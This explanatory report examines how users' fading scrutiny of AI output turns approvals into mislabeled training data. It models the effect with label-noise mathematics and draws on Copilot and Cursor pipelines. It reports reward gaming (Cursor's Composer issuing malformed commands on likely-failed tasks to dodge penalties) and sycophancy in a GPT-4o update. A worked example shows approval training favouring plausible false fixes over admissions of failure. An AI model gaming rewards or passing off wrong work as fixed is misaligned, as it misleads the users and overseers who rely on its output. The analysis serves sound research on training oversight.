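# How declining user checks of AI output put systematic errors into training labels

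## How a user's approval becomes a training label

Companies that build AI models train them partly on signs that users were satisfied, such as a click on an accept button, a thumbs-up, an edit left in place, or a conversation that continues without complaint. These signs are easy to collect and come from people doing real work, but a user can be satisfied with output that is wrong. If people also check a system less closely the longer it has been right, a growing share of its mistakes will be labeled as successes.

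Suppose a programmer has worked all week with a coding assistant, a program that proposes changes to her code as she types. She has accepted fifty of its changes and had no trouble with any of them. The fifty-first fetches customer orders from a database in pages of a hundred, and it drops the last page whenever the number of orders is an exact multiple of a hundred. The code runs and looks like the other fifty changes, so she glances at it and presses Tab to accept it. The product logs the existing code, the proposed change and her acceptance. The assistant's developer later uses that entry as a positive training example, which trains the model to write similar code in similar situations. A month later, an accountant notices that some orders are missing, and the programmer repairs the function by hand, but nobody corrects the log.

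Her fifty-first change is an *approved error*, a wrong output that received an approval signal.

### Labels and approval signals

In machine learning, a label is the answer that goes with an example. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses the example of animal pictures, each paired with the word "cat" or "dog". The learning algorithm looks for a rule that predicts the word from the picture. For an AI assistant, the example is a request together with the model's output, and the label says whether the output was good. The true label of the fifty-first change is "bad", but its label in the log is "good" because the programmer approved it. *Label noise* is any difference between the labels a model learns from and the true labels.

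An *approval signal* is anything a user does, or doesn't do, that a developer interprets as "this output was good". The plainest example is the thumbs-up. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for users of its Claude models, explains that when a user presses either thumb, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. But few users press either thumb. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3%. This has led to interest in *implicit feedback*, which is approval or rejection that the developer infers from the user's behaviour.

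Coding assistants provide a lot of this feedback. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) classifies suggestions from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, as accepted, explicitly dismissed or ignored. It also counts how many accepted characters are still in place after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Code with an error the programmer hasn't noticed, such as the missing page of orders, would score well on all of these measures. In chat products, the user's next message can serve the same purpose. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for YES or NO, gets a whole sentence, and complains, which tells the developer that the answer failed. A user who simply goes on to the next request hasn't said whether the last answer was good, so a developer who assumes the user was satisfied is treating the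 lack of a complaint as approval.

Developers are open about training on these signals. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on the interactions of individual Copilot users who do not opt out. The data it lists include thumbs ratings and outputs that users accepted or modified. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts enterprise accounts. A year earlier, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. That episode involved answers that people liked too much rather than errors that they overlooked, but thumbs-up data can contain both.

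### From signal to training

The simplest way to train on users' approvals is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer keeps the outputs that users approved and trains the model to reproduce them when it gets similar requests. If an approved output contains an error, the model is trained to reproduce the error too. The Copilot team does something close to this. One of its pipelines replays recordings of editing sessions and treats what the programmer actually did as the right answer. Simple rules for choosing good examples let in weak edits and threw away useful ones, so the team had another language model judge each candidate before it entered the training set. A bad edit that a programmer accepted must also pass this judge to become a training example.

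Alternatively, the developer can train a *reward model*, which learns from human judgments to score outputs. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model generalises, a user's approval of buggy code may lead it to give high scores to similar bugs in code that no user has seen.

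Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, fit reward models to signals such as clicks, copies and skips. They assume that a user copies an answer if and only if the user likes it and is also disposed to act on that, as people looking up a fact often are and people having a chat mostly aren't. A missing copy is therefore weak evidence that the user disliked the answer, and most of the paper's mathematics is for estimating which uncopied answers were good. A copy, however, is treated as proof that the user liked the answer. The scheme divides answers into four groups (liked or disliked, with a user who acts or one who doesn't), and none of them includes answers that the user copied but should have rejected. The experiments also exclude such answers, because Wang and colleagues started from answers with known ratings and simulated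 a copy only where the rating was good. This is defensible for modeling preference, since the programmer did like her fifty-first change. Wang and colleagues did not set out to model correctness, and using their scheme for that would mean assuming that users never copy a wrong answer.

Copilot's own reward combines mechanical checks, such as whether the code still compiles, with grades from a general-purpose language model, which plays a similar role to a reward model but follows written instructions. To tune those instructions, the team compares the grader's verdicts with a record of user signals such as acceptance and dismissal, and an AI agent then rewrites the instructions in response to the disagreements. The team repeated this for 24 rounds. In the example of the missing page of orders, a grader that spotted the bug would fail the edit, but the record would show that the user accepted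 it, so the comparison would count the grader's correct verdict as an error. One such case would hardly change the instructions, and the team acknowledges that the signals can be noisy. Still, the tuning mostly made the grader less severe. Cases where it failed edits recorded as good fell by 8.4%, while cases where it passed edits recorded as bad fell by 1.1%.

The most direct method turns each mark, good or bad, into reward without a scorer in between. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model this way. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example in which the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1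 − *p*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated (it also takes account of the suggestion's size, for instance), but the example shows that the training aims for suggestions users will accept, with no term in the formula for the chance that the code is right.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the method that uses even cruder labels. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance, and ten seconds without Tab counts as rejection.

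In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the next version, as often as every five hours. They judged the results partly by how often edits stayed in users' code and how often users sent dissatisfied follow-ups. Most feedback reaches Composer within an hour of the edit. If a programmer discovers the missing orders after a month, Cursor will have released more than a hundred newer versions by then at the fastest pace.

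Small decisions about which cases to count can affect what a model learns. Cursor at first discarded every case in which Composer issued a malformed command. Composer then learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those cases were never penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures, which it could do because malformed commands are easy to detect automatically. Bugs that users don't notice are not as easy to detect this way.

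### Checking, complacency and bias

However an approval becomes a label, the label's quality depends on what the user did before approving. *Checking* means the user's own effort to find out whether an output is right, such as reading the code, running it, or looking up the citation. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the user notices and rejects. It equals the chance that the user checks multiplied by the chance that a check finds the error. A programmer who checks half of the code changes she gets, and finds four in five bugs when she checks, has a catch rate of 40%. If she starts checking only one change in ten, her catch rate drops to 8%, even though she is as good at finding bugs as before.

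Two easily confused terms come from research on how people work with automatic equipment, especially in aviation. *Automation complacency* is monitoring a usually reliable machine less than the situation requires. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no advice. A night guard who stops looking at the camera screens because the alarm has always worked is complacent, even on nights when nobody breaks in. A driver who follows her satnav the wrong way down a one-way street shows automation bias, though she may have been watching the road the whole time.

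*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, ties complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It identifies bias by the errors in what the operator decides, which include acting on bad advice (commission) and missing what the machine failed to flag (omission). The review also argues that the two overlap, with attention central to both. They look the same in the log but affect the catch rate at different points. Complacency mainly lowers the chance that the programmer checks. Bias acts later, when she reads the function, has a doubt about the last page, and lets it go because the assistant is usually right.

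The words "than the situation calls for" make the definition of complacency depend on a judgment. Someone who checks a reliable machine less may just be using their time sensibly.

### Where the wrong labels fall

Wrong labels can be nearly harmless or quite damaging, depending on which examples they are attached to. The same is true of a cashier's mistakes in sorting banknotes into genuine and forged.

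With *random noise*, every example is equally likely to be mislabeled. For instance, a cashier separating genuine banknotes from forgeries might put one note in a hundred in the wrong tray because her hand slips, whatever the note. With *class-conditional noise*, the probability of error depends only on the true class. The cashier never refuses a genuine note, but she accepts one forgery in five, regardless of how well it is made. With *instance-dependent noise*, the probability depends on the particular example. The cashier catches crude forgeries and accepts good ones. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical diagnosis from images as the standard case of instance-dependent noise, because the quality or difficulty of the image determines how likely the doctor is to make a mistake.

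Random noise is the benign kind of label error. Diochnos explains that the better of two rules still looks better on average despite the noise, so enough data can make up for it.

Approved errors cannot be random in this sense, because by definition they occur only on wrong outputs. If the user is equally likely to miss any wrong output, the noise is class-conditional. If she misses subtle bugs more often than glaring ones, it is instance-dependent. Both patterns can be called *model-correlated label noise*, because the label errors occur where the model itself errs. A similar problem arises when a trained model labels new data for its successor. Diochnos notes that such a model can be systematically biased on some parts of the data, where its labels may be wrong more than half the time. A user who approves without looking does much the same thing, since her label in effect treats the model's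 output as correct. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) creates this kind of noise deliberately, corrupting labels according to a model's predictions and uncertainty to make the mistakes more like those of real annotators.

### The claim in three links

Cursor's engineers have an argument for why live users should make a good teacher. In a simulation, a model that cheats just posts a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so that Jackson and colleagues regard each attempt to game the reward as a bug report in effect. That works as long as the users notice. The claim that they increasingly won't, and that models suffer for it, has three links:

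1. People check a system's output less after it has often been right.
2. The errors they miss are not a random sample of the errors the system makes.
3. Training on the resulting labels harms the model.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A programmer whose tests run automatically on every change checks the fifty-first as thoroughly as the first. Someone who never checked anything cannot start checking less. Her approvals were poor labels from the first day, so the system's run of successes did not cause the problem.

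If people check less and miss errors at random, the labels make the model look better than it is without favouring any particular kind of mistake. The problem is more serious if the missed errors have something in common, for instance if they are in code that compiles or in subjects where the model has earned the user's trust.

Even badly skewed labels may have little effect on training. If a model is right 49 times in 50, most approvals from a user who never checks its output will still be correct. Developers also combine user signals with others, such as automated tests and graders, and OpenAI describes thumbs data as one of several reward signals. Whether flawed approvals harm a model depends on what it is compared with. A model that learned from them could well be worse than one that learned from perfect labels, but still better than one that learned nothing from its users.

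## Theories of why people check less after a run of correct outputs

There are at least three reasons a user might check less after a system has often been right. Checking may no longer be worth the time. Other work may draw her attention away from a system that seldom needs it. Or she may keep looking, but expect so few errors that she needs stronger evidence to believe she has found one. All three can apply to the same person at once, but they lead to different predictions about who stops checking and what would get them to start again.

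### When a check stops paying for itself

In the economic account, a user checks as long as the expected error rate, multiplied by the loss from an uncaught error, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose that a check takes one minute and always catches an error, and that an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average as long as she expects more than one output in 60 (about 1.7%) to be wrong.

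Suppose a user doesn't know the error rate and starts with a uniform prior, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* correct outputs in a row, Bayes' rule puts her expected error rate at 1/(*n* + 2). It starts at one in two and falls to one in 12 after ten correct outputs and one in 60 after 58. If a check takes a minute and catching an error saves an hour, then after 58 correct outputs a check saves a minute on average, so checking no longer saves her time overall.

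If the assistant's true error rate is 1%, she is right to stop checking, because unchecked errors lose her an average of only 0.6 minutes per output. About 56% of users (0.99 to the power of 58) will get 58 correct outputs in a row. The others find an error before then and check for longer, but they also stop eventually because their estimates of the error rate settle near 1%.

If the true error rate is 5%, unchecked errors waste an average of three minutes per output, so checking still saves time. Yet about 5% of users will find that their first 58 outputs are all correct and stop checking. A user who catches one error in *n* outputs estimates the error rate at 2/(*n* + 2), so she keeps checking until output 118, and few users get that far without catching another error. Altogether, about 6% of users stop at some point because they happened to see fewer errors, although they reasoned exactly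 as the other 94% did.

The rule ignores that a check also helps her decide whether to check later outputs. A user who planned ahead would therefore continue past 58, and how far would depend on how sure she wanted to be. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a standard statistical result: to be 95% confident that an error rate is below some threshold, one needs about 3 divided by that threshold in checks without an error. Here that is about 180 checks. With a 5% error rate, only one user in 10,000 would get such a run and stop by mistake. But with a 1% error rate, only one in six would get it, and the rest would keep making checks they don't need.

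How much users check depends on their starting belief about the AI's reliability as well as on the run of correct answers. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models perceived reliability as a weighted average of the reliability users were told and the share of answers they have seen to be right, with the stated figure weighted as if it were some number of observed answers. The uniform prior is equivalent to being told "50%" and giving that the weight of two answers. A user who hears "99% reliable" and gives it the weight of 100 answers starts with an expected error rate of 1%, so by the rule above she never checks anything. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, similarly says that optimistic advertising based on benchmark scores can lead users to check less or stop altogether.

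Checks sometimes miss errors, and people can choose how long to look. Lijo models a check as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In one example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an uncaught error is as bad as losing 600 minutes. It is then best not to check at all if the error rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time keeps the rate of uncaught errors at the threshold, however often the assistant is wrong. That time is about 12 minutes per output if one in ten is wrong, and about 4 minutes if one in fifty is.

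When the assistant improves from 10% errors to 2%, the user's catch rate falls from 92% to 58% even though she isn't complacent, and the labels from her approvals contain about as many errors as before. This result depends on the shape of the search curve, and Lijo finds that the error rate in the labels drifts with other curves.

In the same model, misplaced trust wastes more time than it saves. If a user believes the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does, and its true error rate is above 8.5%, she spends about 12 fewer minutes on each output. After including the time someone spends dealing with the additional errors, the total loss is 33.5 minutes.

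The economic account predicts that people will check more when errors do more harm, when checking takes less effort, or when they are told that the error rate is high. Lijo tested the effect of the stated error rate on an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer went from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything near the point where, under the costs in its prompt, checking and not checking were equally costly. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The account therefore fits at least one reviewer that was told the costs, but most people who use a coding assistant have never worked out what an uncaught bug costs them.

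### Attention that goes elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model explains reduced checking less by calculation and more by competing demands on attention. An operator with several tasks attends to the ones that need her, and a machine that seldom fails rarely needs her. She can therefore check it less without having decided that checking is a waste of time. For example, a programmer who reads every change on a quiet morning may press Tab without reading when she is also answering messages, even though her opinion of the assistant hasn't changed.

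If competition for attention explains the decline, checking should fall most when people have other tasks to do, and someone with nothing else to do should mostly keep checking. The studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* fit this. They also found complacency among both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals and persisted despite training and instructions. This persistence is hard to reconcile with a purely economic account, in which a credible warning that the machine makes mistakes should lead people to expect more errors and so check more.

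However, the model is harder to refute than the economic one. It explains complacency and bias as the result of interaction between the person, the situation and the machine. It has no formula for how much each contributes, so researchers can always attribute a surprising result to one of them.

An economist could also reply that the attention a check takes can be counted as time. If a minute of checking disrupts work worth two more minutes, the check takes three minutes in total, and in the earlier example it stops being worthwhile after 18 successes instead of 58. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, developed a model of this kind to explain why people were so unprepared for the financial crisis and the Fukushima accident. Its agents plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. They end up unprepared for an event if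 it is improbable, the right response to it is unrelated to what they normally do, and each agent's best action rises and falls with what the others do. A bug in a usually reliable assistant's code meets the first two conditions, because it is improbable and the right response is to reject code that the user would normally accept.

Raising the stakes without changing the workload could separate the two accounts. If users are weighing the effort of checking against the harm from a missed error, they should go back to checking. If their attention has drifted to other tasks, higher stakes may have little effect until someone removes those tasks.

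### Expecting nothing to be wrong

The third explanation comes from research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray or a tumour in a mammogram. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which cutting the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

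Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets are rare. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably get worse. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, since the smaller studies reported more extreme results, a common sign that weaker findings went unpublished.

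Some of this caution is good reasoning. Suppose the programmer sees an odd line of a kind that is 20 times as common in wrong code as in right code. If half of the assistant's changes are wrong, the odd line means a 95% chance of an error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 17%, so she is right to be less alarmed. But if a check takes a minute and an uncaught error takes up an hour, ignoring the line would lose her ten minutes on average, so skipping the check is a mistake by the economic rule.

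Several of the search studies use two thresholds, one for how much evidence people need to call something a target and one for how long they look before giving up. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes another version, in which people accumulate evidence towards one of two verdicts and start closer to "nothing here" when targets are rare. If either version applies to AI output, users will miss more errors even in the outputs they do check. A developer who measured how long users spent reading would see only part of the decline.

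The expectation itself seems to matter. In one study that Caruso and colleagues review, experimenters falsely told observers that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses, and the observers became more willing to report targets.

It is less clear how strongly this applies to someone using an AI assistant. In the pooled studies, the shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the shift reversed in some sorting tasks, and people began to put borderline cases into a category as it became rare. A programmer who hears nothing further about her code might similarly start to object to harmless quirks. In practice she gets partial feedback, since she quickly finds out if the code doesn't run but may never find out that it drops orders.

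### Why stopping tends to last

A user who checks everything learns about every error her checks can find. Once she stops, she learns only about the errors that surface by themselves, through a crash or a question from an accountant. Biswas (2026) built this into a simulation of 400 users in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. Simulated users who verify an answer learn whether it was right, while those who accept it unverified get a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism. Biswas assumed this bias rather than measuring it in people, but the earlier example shows how it could arise.

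Suppose a user stops checking after a lucky run of 58 correct outputs from an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time. If one in five of the errors she misses comes to light promptly, and she counts every other output as a success, she sees an error rate of 1%. She would start checking again if her estimate of the error rate rose above one in 60, and one error in fewer than 118 outputs would be enough to raise it that far. But she has a 55% chance of getting through the next 60 outputs without seeing an error, and after that a single error is no longer enough. The longer she goes without checking, the more her estimate drifts towards 1%, at which not checking looks like the right decision. More than a third of missed errors would have to surface for the long-run record to correct her.

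A user could estimate the AI's accuracy more carefully by counting only the outputs she has checked. Her estimate would then stay where it was when she stopped checking, so it would still give her no reason to start again.

It is uncertain how people remember outcomes they never saw. *Constructivist Coding*, a study in *Psychological Science*, examined decisions in which people received feedback on only a biased selection of outcomes. They used general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their memory of it, rather than only recording what they had observed. Someone who believes the assistant is generally right would presumably remember unchecked outputs as correct. Yet the selective feedback did not impair performance in that study, so filling in missing outcomes from general knowledge may often work well enough.

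Colleagues might supply some of the missing evidence. In Biswas's simulation, overreliance (unverified use, weighted by how wrong the answers were) stayed at about 0.30 when users learned from each other's experiences. But it rose to about 0.51 when seeing others skip checks also made skipping more attractive.

### Rational or complacent?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected in 2000 to calling this behaviour complacent. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal when the cause may be "poor systems design". They also argued more broadly that checking less is often optimal. Someone who divides her attention perfectly among several instruments will still sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a failure occurs, so a missed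 failure doesn't prove that she was complacent. Proving it would require knowing how much monitoring was optimal and showing that she did less.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to establish how often people should check an automatic task in a flight simulation where only one of several tasks was automatic. Its results are mixed evidence for complacency. According to the model, people should have looked at the automatic task equally often however reliable it was. Those with constantly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency from growing trust should have made them less efficient.

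In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the word "complacency" and asking instead whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. In the worked example, a user who stops checking an assistant with a 5% error rate has failed to see the risk, while one who stops at a 1% error rate has accepted a risk worth taking. British rail investigators found a case of failing to see the risk near Doncaster in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from a site with trains still running, and nothing happened. They did the same after lunch, with only that one success behind them, and had a near miss.

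Moray and Inagaki's objection is a good defence of the user, but it makes little difference to the training labels. A user who is right to stop checking when 1% of outputs are wrong approves every one of 100 outputs, including the wrong one, just as a careless user would. A developer also cannot tell from her behaviour alone which kind of user she is.

Her optimum also leaves out the label's value to the developer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar conflict between workers and employers. In its main numerical example, a worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12 and bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. A worker who is poor at finding errors may then hand work to the AI with little or no checking, which is best for the worker and bad for the employer, even though nobody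 in the model is biased or misinformed. A tiny difference in the ability to verify can also move a worker from careful checking to none.

Unlike an employer, the developer of an AI model usually doesn't pay the user and may never learn the consequences of her mistakes. At an error rate of 1% and one minute per check, she would spend 100 minutes to catch one error and save herself 60, so providing the correct label would leave her with a net loss of 40 minutes. If the assistant improved to one error in a thousand, she would lose 940 minutes, and she would have no reason to provide the label unless the developer offered her something in return.

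## The mathematics of approvals that miss the model's errors

A developer could work out how many errors end up among its positive examples from three numbers. Let *e* be the share of an assistant's outputs that are wrong, *v* the chance that a user checks an output, and *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. Assume for now that users approve every right output. They reject a wrong one only if they check it and find the error, which has probability *vd*. This is the catch rate, so

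P(approve | wrong) = 1 − *vd*.

Out of all outputs, users approve the share 1 − *e* that is right and a further *e*(1 − *vd*) that is wrong. Together these come to 1 − *evd*, so the share of errors among approvals is

*e*(1 − *vd*) / (1 − *evd*).

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. Users check 80% of the outputs and catch 90% of the errors in those they check, so they reject 72 of the 100 wrong outputs. They approve the other 28 along with the 900 correct ones, so errors make up 3.0% of the 928 approvals.

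Later, the developer has halved the error rate to 5%, but users have grown used to good output and check only 30% of it. Each check is as likely to catch an error as before, so the catch rate is now 27%. On average, users reject 13.5 of the 50 wrong outputs and approve 36.5, which is 3.7% of all approvals. The assistant makes half as many errors, yet more of them reach the training data as positive examples. To keep the number of wrong outputs approved at 28, users would have had to check about 49% of outputs.

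Meanwhile, the rejection rate has fallen from 7.2% to 1.35%. A developer who measured errors by rejections would conclude that the assistant had become five times as reliable, when it was only twice as reliable as before.

It also matters which outputs have the wrong labels. In the early period, 28 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, all of them approvals of errors. If a software fault had flipped 28 labels at random instead, only about 3 of the 100 errors would have been approved. The other 25 flips would have marked right outputs as bad, a small loss out of 900. Errors would make up 0.3% of approvals instead of 3.0%.

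### When all errors are equally easy to miss

Even the later labels need not steer the model in the wrong direction. Suppose that users are equally likely to catch any error, whatever it looks like. If an output has probability *q* of being right, the chance that they approve it is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *vd*) = 1 − *vd*(1 − *q*).

As long as *vd* is above zero, the approval rate rises with *q*, so a model that learns to get more approval also learns to be right more often. The gap in approval between right and wrong outputs is *vd*, which shrinks from 72 percentage points in the early period to 27 in the later one. Less checking weakens the training signal, but the signal still favours right outputs.

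*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting particles in astronomy, makes the same point about class-conditional noise in general. A learner can find the best scoring function directly from the noisy labels, and the only difficulty is where to put the cut-off, though that difficulty can be serious. If a developer builds a filter to pass any output users would more likely than not approve, and users catch 72% of errors, the filter passes every output with more than a 31% chance of being right. If users catch only 27% of errors, it passes everything, because they approve even outputs that are certain to be wrong 73% of the time.

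A developer who knows the catch rate can correct for this. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives the right cut-off for labels with known error rates. To pass only outputs that are more likely right than wrong, the filter should require an approval probability above 64% in the early period and 86.5% in the later one.

They also derive a way to reweight the labels so that training on them gives the same result, on average, as training on the true labels. Their formula leaves each approval as it is and counts each rejection as 1/*vd* bad labels minus (1 − *vd*)/*vd* good ones. In the early period, a rejection therefore counts as 1.39 bad labels minus 0.39 good ones. The 72 rejections become 100 bad labels and reduce the good labels from 928 to 900, matching the true totals. In the later period, a rejection counts as 3.7 bad labels minus 2.7 good ones,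 and the totals again match the true ones, at 50 bad and 950 good.

If every error is equally easy to catch, the errors that users reject are a fair sample of all errors. The correction can then use each rejected error to represent some of the approved ones, without identifying which approvals were wrong. Natarajan and colleagues point out that learning from positive and unlabeled examples is a version of the same problem. In an approval log, the rejections are the reliable labels, while approved outputs may be right or wrong. In a test on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods classified over 88% of cases correctly even though 40% of the training labels were wrong.

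The correction needs more data as the catch rate falls, because there are fewer rejections and each carries more weight, so chance has a larger effect. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound, the main term for this uncertainty is proportional to 1/*vd*. When the catch rate drops from 72% to 27%, keeping that term constant takes about seven times as much data.

Estimating errors from rejections also requires an up-to-date catch rate. If the developer measured a rate of 72% in the early period and still uses it in the later one, it will estimate 19 errors per 1,000 outputs from 13.5 rejections, when there are actually 50 errors. The developer can keep the rate current by planting known errors and counting how many of them users reject.

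### When some errors are easier to miss than others

The situation is worse if users catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose a programmer asks the assistant to fix a bug that it can't fix. It might admit failure, or it might produce a change that only looks like a fix. Neither does what she asked for, but suppose users approve 30% of the admissions and 85% of the false fixes, which makes the catch rates 70% and 15%.

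Training on approvals favours a plausible wrong answer over an admission that the model doesn't have the answer. With the example rewards Cursor gave for its Tab model (0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection), the average reward is 0.60 for the plausible wrong answer and 0.05 for the admission.

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar effect. Suppose that on tasks it can't do, the assistant at first admits failure half the time and gives a plausible wrong answer the other half. The developer keeps the approved responses, trains the assistant to produce them in the same proportions, and repeats this. The share of admissions falls from 50% to 26% after one round, 11% after two and 4% after three. Meanwhile, the approval rate on these tasks rises from 57.5% to 83%, although the assistant still hasn't completed any of them.

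Reweighting by the average catch rate doesn't help. If users reject 70 of 100 admissions and 15 of 100 plausible wrong answers, the average catch rate is 42.5%, so the correction scales the rejections up to about 165 and 35. The total of 200 failures is right, but the developer would conclude that 65 of the 100 plausible wrong answers were good.

On tasks that the assistant can do, training still favours the right answer, because the example assumes that users always approve it. But the approval rate for a right answer is only 15 points higher than for a plausible wrong one, compared with 70 points higher than for an admission. Training on approvals therefore removes errors less effectively when users are less likely to notice them. The assumption is also generous, because users may reject a right answer that is unwelcome or looks odd. If they approve such an answer only 80% of the time,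 training will favour a plausible wrong answer with 85% approval.

When two kinds of output are each sometimes right, different catch rates can also lead users to approve the less reliable kind more often. Suppose short scripts are right 60% of the time and users catch 90% of the errors in them, while long reports are right 40% of the time and users catch 30% of the errors. Users will then approve 64% of the scripts and 82% of the reports.

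Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give conditions under which this can't happen. Roughly, label errors must be most common on the outputs whose correctness is hardest to predict. For approvals, a further condition means that errors must be no easier to catch in outputs that are more likely to be right. The scripts and reports don't meet this condition, because the scripts are both more reliable and easier to check. Menon and colleagues find no general guarantee for the ranking without such conditions, because label errors may have no particular relationship to the truth.

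### Many reviewers, or none

Developers pool approvals from many users, which helps when users miss errors independently but not when they all miss the same ones. Suppose ten users review the same code change and each has a 28% chance of missing an error in it. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about three times in a million. But the 28% miss rate could also arise because 72% of errors are visible to anyone who looks and the other 28% are invisible to everyone. All ten users will then approve 28% of the errors, just as one user would.

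How the developer combines the verdicts also matters. If each user misses 73% of errors independently, a majority of three will approve 82% of them, which is worse than relying on one user. The developer could instead count an output as bad if anyone rejects it, in which case ten users would let through only 4% of errors. But users sometimes reject correct outputs too. If each does so 5% of the time, independently, this rule would reject 40% of correct outputs with ten users.

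Most products show an output to only one user, so the reward model does the pooling by learning from many users' verdicts on similar outputs. More data makes its estimates of approval rates more precise. But if users approve 85% of plausible wrong answers and 30% of admissions, the reward model will still score the wrong answers higher after a million more verdicts. Diochnos similarly cautions that labels from crowdsourcing or automated rules can be systematically biased as well as noisy.

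As *v* approaches zero, users approve nearly everything, and the model's output becomes its label. Supervised fine-tuning on approved outputs then trains the model to do what it already does, including its errors. In reinforcement learning, right and wrong outputs earn the same reward. This doesn't necessarily make the model worse, but the approvals no longer make it more accurate.

Reweighting can't fix labels like these. With a catch rate of 1%, each rejection would count as 100 bad labels minus 99 good ones, and with a catch rate of zero there would be no rejections to reweight. Menon and colleagues describe the general limit, in which a wrong output is as likely to get a "good" label as a right one, so the labels are independent of the truth.

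At that point, approvals mainly reflect qualities other than correctness. Suppose users approve right outputs one percentage point more often than wrong ones, and friendly outputs five points more often than curt ones. Training on their approvals will then change the assistant's tone more than its accuracy.

### What an approval log cannot reveal

A developer can't tell from approvals and rejections alone whether its users are missing many errors. The rejection rate is the error rate times the catch rate, *e* × *vd*, so many combinations of the two give the same rejection rate. Each row below shows a combination that produces 30 rejections in 1,000 outputs.

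| Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Rejections | Approved errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 15% | 30 | 170 |

If users reject 3% of outputs, the developer could have an excellent assistant with careful users or a poor one with careless users. The developer can infer that at least 3% of the outputs are wrong only if users never reject correct ones.

Tracking the rejection rate over time doesn't show whether the model is making fewer errors or users are catching fewer of them. In the earlier example, the rate fell from 7.2% to 1.35% because the error rate halved and users checked much less. The same fall would have occurred if users had kept catching 72% of errors and the error rate had dropped to 1.9%, or if the error rate had stayed at 10% and the catch rate had dropped to 13.5%.

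Collecting more data of the same kind does not necessarily correct systematic label errors. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) studies label errors whose probability depends on both the example and its true label. It proves that, in the worst case, no method can learn the best classifier from such labels alone, however many there are.

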